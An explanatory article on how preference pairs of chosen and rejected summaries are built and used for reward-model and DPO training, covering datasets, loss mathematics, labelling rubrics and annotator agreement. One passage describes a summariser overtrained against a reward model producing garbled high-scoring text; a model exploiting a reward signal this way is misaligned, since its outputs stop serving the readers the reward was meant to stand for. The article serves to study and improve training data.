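# Building preference pairs from chosen and rejected summaries: how the pairs are made and what makes a rejected summary a useful contrast

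## What a preference pair is and how training uses it

A preference pair is one text with two summaries of it, one labelled better than the other. The better one is the chosen summary and the other is the rejected summary. Developers use collections of such pairs to improve language models that summarise, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce summaries that people wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the SFT objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. The model can learn this distinction from preference pairs, because the rejected summary is an example of what to avoid.

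Take an invented news item:

> The city council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge. The closure starts in March and will last eight months. Engineers need the time to replace corroded supports that an inspection found last autumn. Drivers will have to cross the river at Station Road, two miles north. Shop owners near the bridge told councillors that they expect to lose trade.

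The chosen summary reads: "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge for eight months from March while engineers replace corroded supports." The rejected summary is the same sentence with "three months" in place of "eight months".

Most of the rejected summary is true, and it is not badly written. It gets the vote, the bridge and the starting month right. The label "rejected" is only relative, so the three-month version would be the chosen one if it were paired with a summary that also got the vote and the bridge wrong.

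### Where the articles and summaries come from

Most work on preference pairs for summaries uses three datasets. One of them, CNN/DailyMail, consists of news stories from the two outlets' websites and their bullet-point highlights. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) put the highlights back in their original order to form summaries of several sentences. The articles average 781 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the summaries 56, according to *Get To The Point* (2017).

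XSum contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence introduction typically written by the article's author. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced the dataset to discourage copying. In XSum, 36% of the words in the summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and DailyMail.

TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") is a collection of Reddit posts whose writers added their own short summaries. Völske, Potthast and colleagues collected the posts in *TL;DR* (2017), and Stiennon and colleagues filtered them down to 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues then paid people to compare summaries of these posts, which is why so much of the evidence on human preferences concerns Reddit and not news. They chose not to use CNN/DailyMail because copying from the article works too well there. Their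 labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, the human-written summary included in the dataset. A reference summary is therefore not necessarily a good candidate for the chosen side of a pair.

All three datasets supply one summary per text, but a pair needs two. The second usually comes from a model, so the decoding method matters. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoding method is the rule for choosing among those tokens. For example, after "close the Mill Street bridge for", a model might assign 70% to "eight", 20% to "three" and 10% to "several".

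Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "eight". Beam search extends several unfinished summaries at once and returns the one with the highest total probability, so it can accept a less likely word early on if the words after it are probable enough to make up for it. Temperature sampling draws each token at random, using probabilities that a number called the temperature can sharpen or flatten. At temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and "three" turns up about one time in five. At temperature 2, probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent become roughly 52, 28 and 20. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) note in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* that high temperatures raise the risk of words unrelated to the source.

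### Training a reward model

The older use of preference pairs is to train a reward model, which gives a summary of an article a single score. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned summariser by adding a layer that outputs one number. Nobody tells the model what the number should be. Training fits the scores to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers the chosen summary at σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

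$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_c - r_r\big)$$

Suppose the model scores the chosen eight-month summary 1.2 and the rejected three-month summary 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of judgements would favour the chosen summary. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the model would predict 31% for the chosen summary and the loss would be 1.17. Training raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one in proportion to the probability the model gives the rejected summary, which is 31% in the first case. If the scores were 4.0 and 0.4, that probability would be under 3% and the pair would barely change the model.

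The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. A single score therefore can't be interpreted until someone sets a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues did this after training by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

They then used the reward model to train the summariser by reinforcement learning. The reward model scores each summary the summariser writes, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty grows as the summariser diverges from its SFT version, partly to keep it from writing summaries unlike any in the reward model's training data. The reward model's score applies to the whole summary and does not identify the word "three" as what lowered it.

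### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the summariser on the pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits DPO with making this kind of training cheaper and much easier to try, but considers the choice among DPO and its many variants far less important than the initial model and the data. That is a good reason to care about how people build the pairs.

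The derivation starts from the same goal as before, high reward with little drift. That goal has an exact solution. The ideal model's probability for a summary is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that all the probabilities for that article add up to 1. Here r is the reward, β sets how strongly training resists drift, and the starting model is a frozen copy of the summariser from before preference training. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to summary y of article x, and π_ref(y | x) for the starting model's probability. The log-ratio s(y) is the logarithm of the first divided by the second. Solving for the reward, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, gives

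$$r(x,y) = \beta\,s(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible summary. But it depends only on the article, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same article, so it drops out. What remains is the DPO loss, with m for the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big]$$

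Here y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected summaries. Each log-ratio in the bracket measures how much training has changed one summary's probability.

Suppose that partway through training the chosen summary has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. The model now gives the eight-month summary about 7.4 times its original probability and the three-month summary about a twentieth of its own. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default, which makes the margin 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss 0.47. The next update follows from the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest:

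$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the step, towards the chosen summary and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight, which for this pair is σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The step is therefore the learning rate times 0.1 times 0.38 times the bracket. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the weight is the same for every token in both summaries, so "eight" gets the same multiplier as "council".

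At a margin of 3 the weight falls to 0.05, so a pair the model already separates that well contributes very little. At a margin of −2, where the model has moved the wrong way, the weight is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate. A larger β makes the weight fall sooner. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for TL;DR, and at that value the log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 0.08.

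"Separated" here means further apart than in the starting model. The starting model would already assign a very low probability to a rejected summary about a football match as a summary of the bridge story, but the pair's margin before the first update would still be 0 and its weight 0.5, the same as for every other pair.

### What cancels between the two summaries

The log-probability of a summary is a sum over its tokens, each conditioned on the article and the tokens before it, so we can work through the bracket word by word for the bridge pair. The first thirteen words, up to "bridge for", are the same in both summaries. Their gradients cancel, so this pair does not directly train the model to state the vote correctly. At the fourteenth word, the context is still the same but the words differ, so the update raises the probability of "eight" and lowers that of "three".

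The rest of the sentence, "months from March while engineers replace corroded supports", appears in both summaries, but it follows "eight" in one and "three" in the other. The two gradients for these words are therefore similar but not equal, and they cancel only in part. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) measured this in GPT-2, a small model, using pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The gradients for the differing words pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were much more alike, in some cases almost parallel.

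The updates to words that both summaries share don't always cancel, and what remains can make the chosen summary less likely. Yuan and colleagues analysed a simplified model and two responses that differ in one token, assuming that the shared later words are at least as likely after the chosen token as after the rejected one. In the chosen response, one DPO step leaves the probabilities of the earlier tokens unchanged, raises the probability of the differing token and lowers the probabilities of the later ones. If enough shared text follows the differing token, the decreases can outweigh the increase and make the whole chosen response less likely.

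The loss can decrease even when the chosen summary becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen summary and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin as +2 and −3, although in the first case the model has become less likely to write the chosen summary. When Yuan and colleagues ran DPO on TL;DR with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries tended to fall together, with the rejected ones falling further.

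The same problem occurs in other tasks. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) study the extraction of structured records from text, where a right and a wrong record share nearly all their formatting. They argue that DPO spreads its updates over that formatting instead of the few tokens that decide correctness. *GAW-PO* (2026) keeps every pair and adjusts the penalty on each rejected token according to how its gradient lines up with the gradients of chosen responses. Evidence conflicts on the separate question of how different the two summaries should be.

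Over a whole dataset the arithmetic comes out much the same. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, showed that, if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, the model that minimises the loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where π_w and π_l describe how often a response y occurs among the chosen and among the rejected. If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and training has nothing to learn from, however good the summaries are.

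### Which summary won, but not why or by how much

Both losses take in an article, two summaries and the order of preference. The released TL;DR comparisons also include the model that wrote each summary and, for some pairs, a note from the annotator or a confidence level, according to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024). Neither loss uses this extra information, so training does not distinguish a pair that an annotator found obvious from one that the annotator found hard to decide.

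Lambert's description of DPO as treating every pair with equal weight is compatible with the 0.38 above. The gradient weight depends on how far the model has already moved on a pair, not on how strongly anyone preferred one summary. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) changes the loss to require a bigger gap between the two responses when the preference is stronger.

The pair also doesn't include the reason for the preference. This does little harm in the bridge pair, because the two summaries differ only in the duration. If the rejected summary gave the wrong duration and also ran to three sentences, the label would be the same, and the update would push the model away from both the error and the length.

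## Deciding what should separate the chosen summary from the rejected one

The label on a pair doesn't include the reason for the choice, so whoever builds the pairs has to decide beforehand which differences should determine the chosen summary. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI set out their criteria in a rubric. Labellers scored summaries from 1 to 7 on four axes, with descriptions for scores of 1, 4 and 7.

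| Axis | Question | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the post's important information is there? | Nothing relevant | At least one important piece is missing | All of it |
| Accuracy | Do the facts match the post? | Completely wrong or invented | At least one substantial statement that the post lacks or contradicts | No false or misleading statements |
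| Coherence | Is the summary easy to understand on its own? | Impossible to understand | Mistakes or confusing phrasing get in the way a little | Perfectly clear |
| Overall quality | How well does it represent the post? | Terrible | Acceptable, with a lot of room for improvement | Excellent |

Accuracy has an extra rule. Any statement that the post lacks or contradicts, however small, limits the score to 5.

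These scores were for evaluating finished models. For the comparisons that became training pairs, labellers used a looser list of criteria: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, with the earlier ones counting for more. According to the instructions, there were no firm rules for trading one criterion off against another, and labellers would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

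The rubric is still in use. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes the four axes in a prompt for an AI model that labels pairs of summaries. Newer rubrics differ on some rules. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lets human annotators accept a claim about general knowledge that the article takes for granted, if a credible outside source confirms it. Suppose an article mentions a prime minister by surname only and the summary adds the first name. OpenAI's rule would cap that summary's accuracy score at 5, while the 2026 guidelines would accept the addition. Two teams could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways even if each applied its own rubric correctly.

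### Five rejected versions of the bridge summary

The chosen summary of the bridge story was "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge for eight months from March while engineers replace corroded supports." Each version below is worse in one way.

| What is wrong | Rejected summary |
|---|---|
| Unsupported fact | The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge for eight months from March while engineers replace corroded supports at a cost of £4 million. |
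| Missing key fact | The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge while engineers replace corroded supports. |
| Poor coherence | Eight months from March, the council voted it 7 to 2, engineers replace corroded supports while the Mill Street bridge to close. |
| Padding | The council held a vote about the Mill Street bridge. The vote was 7 to 2 for closing the bridge. The bridge will close for eight months from March, and during those eight months engineers will replace corroded supports. |
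| Copying | The city council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge. The closure starts in March and will last eight months. Engineers need the time to replace corroded supports that an inspection found last autumn. |

The £4 million is an extrinsic error, because the article gives no cost. The "three months" in the earlier example was an intrinsic error, because it contradicted the article's figure of eight. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found at least one of these kinds of error in more than 70% of the one-sentence news summaries it studied. Over 90% of the extrinsic additions were false, so few could be defended as useful background. Many of these additions concern names and quantities, according to *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021). For news, Xie and Ni (2026),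 in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, add invented quotations, distorted causes and wrong times.

The other rows are less clear-cut. Incoherence is easy to spot but probably not worth many pairs, since every model that Stiennon and colleagues tested in 2020 already scored high on coherence. Padding counts against a summary under "conciseness", but it isn't scored on a separate axis.

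Neither of OpenAI's lists mentions copying, and labellers don't seem to mind it. The researchers measured copying as the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also occur, in the same order, in the article. On CNN/DailyMail, the share was 69% for T5, a model fine-tuned on the dataset's highlights, and 37% for the highlights themselves. Labellers still gave T5 the higher overall score, 5.92 against 5.54, and the two sets of summaries were almost the same length. A developer who wants less copying will therefore have to make that an explicit criterion.

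### When the criteria disagree

Most real pairs differ in several ways at once, and the differences can favor different summaries. Stiennon and colleagues give an example from a Reddit forum on wedding planning, where the writer of a post is anxious about shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid she will break down in the shop and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She also can't get her bridal party together to do anything.

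Summary A says she is unsure whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. B is accurate but narrow. A covers more of the post, but the doubt about trying on dresses is invented. Four labellers preferred A and three preferred B.

A majority label would make A the chosen summary, and training would then make the invented doubt more likely. Scoring each criterion separately doesn't settle which summary to choose, because somebody still has to decide how much each score counts. Suppose A gets 4 for accuracy and 5 for coverage, and B gets 7 and 3. B wins by 10 to 9 on a plain sum, but A wins by 14 to 13 if coverage counts double.

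The researchers picked this pair, from ten on which labellers had split, because it shows the conflict, so it doesn't indicate how common such conflicts are. They may be fairly rare. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) treats preference and faithfulness as two separate training objectives for summaries and finds little trade-off between them. But its preference score comes from a small reward model trained on the TL;DR comparisons and its faithfulness score from an automatic detector, and either could miss an error as plausible as the one in A. Labellers may also lean towards coverage in general. In the scores that Stiennon and colleagues collected, models with better coverage also had clearly better overall scores, on both Reddit posts and news.

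### Why the reference summary is an unsafe choice

For news, it is a bad default to make the human-written reference the chosen summary and a model's attempt the rejected one. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of CNN/DailyMail articles to the reference highlights, giving the sentences an average of 6.23 for overall quality, against 5.54 for the highlights.

Much of that gap comes from length. The three opening sentences averaged 475 characters and the highlights 314, and longer summaries cover more. Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the opening sentences would score at 314 characters and got 5.68, only slightly above the highlights.

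The individual failures are a stronger argument than the averages. Of the 143 cases the researchers examined, the opening sentences won by 3 points or more in 20, while the highlights won by a similar margin in only 7. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out one of the article's key points, often because the journalist had written them for someone who had already seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. In 10 of the 20, the highlights contained information that was not in the article, so at least three sets must have had both problems. A pair with one of these as the chosen summary would train a model to leave out key points or add information that isn't in the article.

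XSum has the same problem. The finding about names and quantities comes from annotations of 500 of its human-written reference summaries, so the errors are in the references themselves.

Better references are possible, but they take time to write. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), freelance writers summarised 50 articles from each of the two news datasets, spending roughly 12 to 15 minutes per article. Crowdworkers rated these summaries much higher than the original references. *ALIGNSUM* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a small summariser on just 100 carefully rewritten summaries per dataset and compared it with the same model trained on the full set of original references. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, rose from 28.7 to 40.2 on XSum and from 46.0 to 46.6 on CNN/DailyMail. The test references came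 from the same rewritten set, so part of the gain on XSum must come from matching their style, but training on the 100 rewritten summaries still worked at least as well as training on the full set of originals.

*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaces the original reference summaries with ones written by large language models. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), crowdworkers ranked five summaries of each document, and the human-written reference came last overall. A reference can still be the chosen summary, but only after someone has checked it against the article and compared it with the alternative.

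### How much factual errors count in an overall preference

If people choose between summaries on overall impression, they weigh factual errors against everything else that makes a text pleasant to read. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much such errors affect judgments of overall quality. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models and the datasets' own references. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error. A different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

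The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the errors. Refusing to do the task lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the source, which for a summary means unfaithfulness, lowered it much less. Four of the ten error types showed no effect, but they occurred in under 1% of texts, so an effect would have been very hard to detect.

This could mean that people notice factual errors and forgive them, or that they don't notice them. A second experiment suggests the latter. The researchers generated 1,500 new texts, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or assertive, and carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of texts in which the crowdworkers and the researchers found each kind of error.

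| Tone requested | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Assertive texts contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality (0.68), although this doesn't show which causes which. The researchers acted as their own experts, and only a third of the tasks were news summaries, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The pattern is still worrying, because if labellers prefer confident summaries and miss their mistakes, the pairs will train a model to state errors confidently.

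Asking people directly whether a summary is faithful helps less than one would hope. Strictly, a single false sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared people's labels for whole summaries with two ways of combining five language models' judgments of each sentence: the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence is false, and the average, which is 0.67 if one sentence in three is false. In two of the four datasets, the human labels matched the average better for all five models. In the other two, one of which consisted of CNN/DailyMail summaries, they did so for three of the five.

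They also reviewed some of the summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. On CNN/DailyMail, such cases made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful, and the models were right about 10 of the 13 sentences reviewed. In a mixed set from other sources, they made up 40%, and the models were right about 22 of 28. The low figure for CNN/DailyMail is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out any error that even one of the five models missed. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that 60% of the CNN/DailyMail labels could follow the averaging rule and still produce a gap in correlation of only 0.03.

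People's accounts of what they value don't resolve this either. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed ratings of 29,347 chatbot responses by 1,396 people who had first stated their priorities. On average, participants rated the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100. Yet length, formatting and other features that the survey hadn't mentioned were at least as strongly related to the ratings as text measures of the stated priorities. Those text measures were crude, though, and when the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people did tend to favour models that were strong on their stated priorities. Perhaps people reward the impression of factuality, which an assertive tone provides.

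### One overall label or one per criterion

A single overall label is practical because it is quick to assign, and both reward models and DPO need only one order of preference. It also lets a person weigh how serious an error is, which fixed weights for accuracy and coverage can't do. For example, a person can see that a wrong verdict in a court report matters more than a wrong middle name.

Separate labels are useful because they preserve the reason a summary was chosen, so a developer can find and leave out pairs in which the chosen summary won on coverage despite an invented fact. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for general chat. In a dataset with separate preferences for different aspects of a response, nearly 30% of the samples contained conflicts. The researchers kept the pairs on which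 the aspects agreed most, and training on as little as 30% of the data gave better results than training on all of it. The method hasn't had the same test on summaries, but it would remove pairs like the wedding-dress one.

How much extra time it takes to judge a text in parts depends on how carefully people already read it. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts took 460 seconds to judge a medical answer sentence by sentence, against 239 for the answer as a whole. Agreement improved for correctness but not for the other criteria, and judging only three sentences per answer brought the time back down with similar results. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller difference in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Their annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long answers about a document, and 455 when they also marked the passages they liked or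 disliked and gave reasons. The increase was small because they already had to read closely to choose between the answers. Checking two summaries against a news article should be closer to this second case, if the annotators do check.

However, separate labels still affect each other. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed people a text written for a different request. The text was irrelevant, but people also marked it as factually wrong more often, although its facts were no worse. Their bad overall impression had spread to the individual criteria. Checking individual criteria also influenced overall scores, which tracked errors more closely when people had just checked for them.

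For news pairs, it makes sense to have annotators check each sentence for faithfulness before they choose the better summary. They can still make an overall judgement, but factual errors are more likely to affect it. If they prefer the less faithful summary, the pair needs to be repaired or removed.

An ambiguous pair can be easy to repair. Summary A could be corrected to read, "I'm anxious about trying on wedding dresses, and I doubt my bridal party can get things done." This version can then be the chosen summary in two clear pairs, one with the original A, which is less accurate, and one with B, which covers less.

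## Collecting pairs from human annotators

The most direct way to make a preference pair is to show someone a text and two summaries of it and ask which summary is better. Stiennon and colleagues collected nearly 65,000 of these judgements on Reddit posts. They described the process in unusual detail, so anyone collecting judgements on news summaries can start from their procedure.

In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average. Having learned from this, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for a later project and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, which removes one reason to rush.

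### The OpenAI procedure

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers to do the same and talked through the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group.

New labellers were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons. On some comparisons, they found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

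In the main task, labellers saw the summaries before they saw the post, and wrote down what they took each one to mean, which Stiennon and colleagues call a "naive interpretation". This brings out ambiguities that are hard to notice once you know the story. For example, the version of the bridge summary without dates reads, "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge while engineers replace corroded supports." Someone who hasn't read the article might write that the bridge is about to close, while someone who has will probably fill in "March" without noticing that the summary leaves it out.

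Labellers then compared the two summaries on a 9-point scale, which ran from confidence that A was better to confidence that B was better.

Most pairs went to only one labeller, but 10% to 20% of each person's work came from a shared pool. The researchers used this pool to roughly measure each labeller's quality and to find disagreements to show the labellers. They also occasionally labelled pairs themselves, answered questions in a shared chat room and held video calls about difficult cases. They dismissed the worst-performing labellers.

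Standards can still drift over a long project as labellers get used to the task and new ones join. Most batches therefore included some pairs of a reference summary and a summary from the supervised model. If labellers had begun to prefer one source more often than before, their criteria had probably changed. Their rate of preference stayed roughly constant. This check takes little effort and is worth copying, although it would miss a change that affected both sources equally, such as a growing tolerance for small invented details.

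The procedure took thousands of labeller hours. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) provides figures for a rough estimate of the price on news. Seven professional proofreaders each read 100 articles and ranked three summaries of every article. Each needed 10 to 13 hours and received $325. A ranking of three summaries contains three pairs, so each proofreader produced 300 pairs at about $1.08 per pair. At that rate, labelling 65,000 news pairs once each would cost about $70,000, excluding any training or checking.

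### Where the two summaries came from

The final reward model was trained on about 64,700 labels covering 46 combinations of sources. Six of those combinations accounted for two thirds of the labels.

| One summary | The other summary | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Second supervised model (1.3 billion parameters) | 12,779 |
| Second supervised model | Same model | 11,346 |
| Reference | First supervised model (750 million parameters) | 5,404 |
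| First supervised model | Same model | 5,386 |
| Reinforcement-learned model, stronger penalty on drift | Same model | 4,256 |
| Reinforcement-learned model, weaker penalty on drift | Same model | 4,037 |
| 40 other combinations | | 21,501 |

44% of the labels compared a reference summary with a model's summary, and 41% compared two summaries from the same model. Nearly 12,000 labels involved a summary that an earlier reward model had scored highest among 8 to 512 candidates.

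The collection grew in rounds. The first reward model was trained on 10,790 labels, all involving the smallest supervised model. Later ones used 41,914 labels, then 47,145, then the full set. Summaries from models trained with reinforcement learning appeared in about 2,600 labels in the third round's data and in about 14,700 by the end.

Researchers keep adding new summaries because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several summarisers against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties on drift, and asking labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. A little training against the reward model improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually people liked the higher-scoring summaries less. In one example OpenAI published, about a man who wonders whether he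 is too old for gymnastics, the overtrained summary begins, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Nobody had labelled text like this because no earlier model had written it. Once a summariser starts to write this way, a few thousand comparisons of its output can teach the reward model to give such text low scores.

The exact proportions in the table don't need to be copied, because the researchers had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and think a simpler scheme would probably have worked as well.

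### How often people agreed

In one subset of the data, where both summaries in each pair came from the same 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error are 2 and 4 points, so the difference doesn't show that labellers were better judges than the researchers. Both figures exclude comparisons in which either person had no preference, and choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

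Agreement depended heavily on which kinds of summaries were compared. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries sampled at high temperature from the same model, trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of these, and the weakest labellers agreed with researchers at about the same rate. The easiest comparisons were between a high-temperature sample from a supervised model and the reference summary. Researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of these, and the best labellers agreed with researchers on about 85%.

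When researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that increase must come from one person pointing out an error the other had missed. But people who talk also persuade each other, so 95% agreement doesn't mean 95% of the answers were correct.

Professional annotators also disagree. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, the seven proofreaders agreed less about factuality than the researchers had expected, perhaps because some were more tolerant of vague wording.

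### What a second and third opinion are worth

Labellers in the OpenAI project agreed with each other 72% of the time. With a few assumptions, this is enough to estimate how often one labeller is right. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better, that every labeller picks it with the same probability p on every pair, and that their mistakes are independent. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

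$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

which gives p ≈ 0.83. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92$$

Asking three people instead of one would therefore cut the share of wrong labels from 17% to 8%. There is no answer key to check this against, but we can measure how often the majority agrees with a fourth, equally good judge. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected rate is 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the most common label of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, very close to the predicted 78%.

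A second opinion alone doesn't improve a label, because there is no majority when two people disagree. But when two labellers agree, they are right about 96% of the time. It is therefore more efficient to ask two people first and add a third only for the 28% of pairs on which they differ. This gives the same 92% accuracy as asking three people every time, with an average of 2.28 judgements per pair.

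| How to spend 3,000 judgements | Pairs | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| One per pair | 3,000 | 505 |
| Two per pair, a third to break ties | 1,316 | 99 |
| Three per pair | 1,000 | 75 |

OpenAI usually took one label per pair to get as many pairs as possible.

Some pairs are clearly harder to judge than others. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show two pairs from the OpenAI data that received 22 votes each. In one, both summaries are about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip or go somewhere new, and the vote was 11 to 11. In the other, the writer is dating a married man, and all 22 votes went to the one summary that mentions he is separated from his wife. If every voter had an 83% chance of being right on every pair, an 11-11 split would turn up about once in 3,500 pairs. The road-trip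 summaries are probably equally good, so more votes wouldn't establish that one is better.

How much this matters depends on how common such pairs are. In an extreme case, 44% of the pairs would be obvious to everyone and the other 56% would be coin tosses. Two labellers would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three would also agree with a fourth judge only 72% of the time. The observed 77% is much closer to the 78% from the simple calculation, which suggests that many disagreements were mistakes that a vote can correct. However, the 77% comes only from pairs that enough people had labelled.

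A bigger worry for news is that annotators may not make their mistakes independently. If most people overlook an invented figure in a confidently worded summary, three annotators will all overlook it, and the majority label will look more trustworthy than it is.

Researchers still often collect three judgments per pair when they compare finished models. For *SCURank* (2026), three crowdworkers judged each pair of news summaries, shown in random order so that neither model benefited from always coming first. They rated each summary for faithfulness, conciseness and completeness before giving an overall preference, and a summary needed two votes to win.

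### Interfaces and help from AI

Voting reduces careless mistakes, but the interface can also make the comparison itself easier. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface in which a language model splits two chatbot answers into short claims. The interface places the claims side by side, links similar ones and fades those that matter less to the question. In a test, 160 crowdworkers each made five comparisons with this interface and five with plain text. Accuracy, measured against the existing labels in a dataset of chatbot conversations, was 61.6% with plain text and 66.3% with the interface. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with the interface.

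Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three people who are each 61.6% accurate would be right about 67% of the time. The interface therefore improved accuracy nearly as much as adding two labellers would have, using 18 seconds of one person's time. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because the test used only ten conversations.

Shi and colleagues warn that their design does not suit judgements of coherence, tone or style, which is a problem for summaries. For example, the incoherent version of the bridge summary would be cut into claims such as "The council voted 7 to 2" and "Engineers replace corroded supports", which look fine. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how annotators can hide the claims and read the full text, and they should probably do that for every summary.

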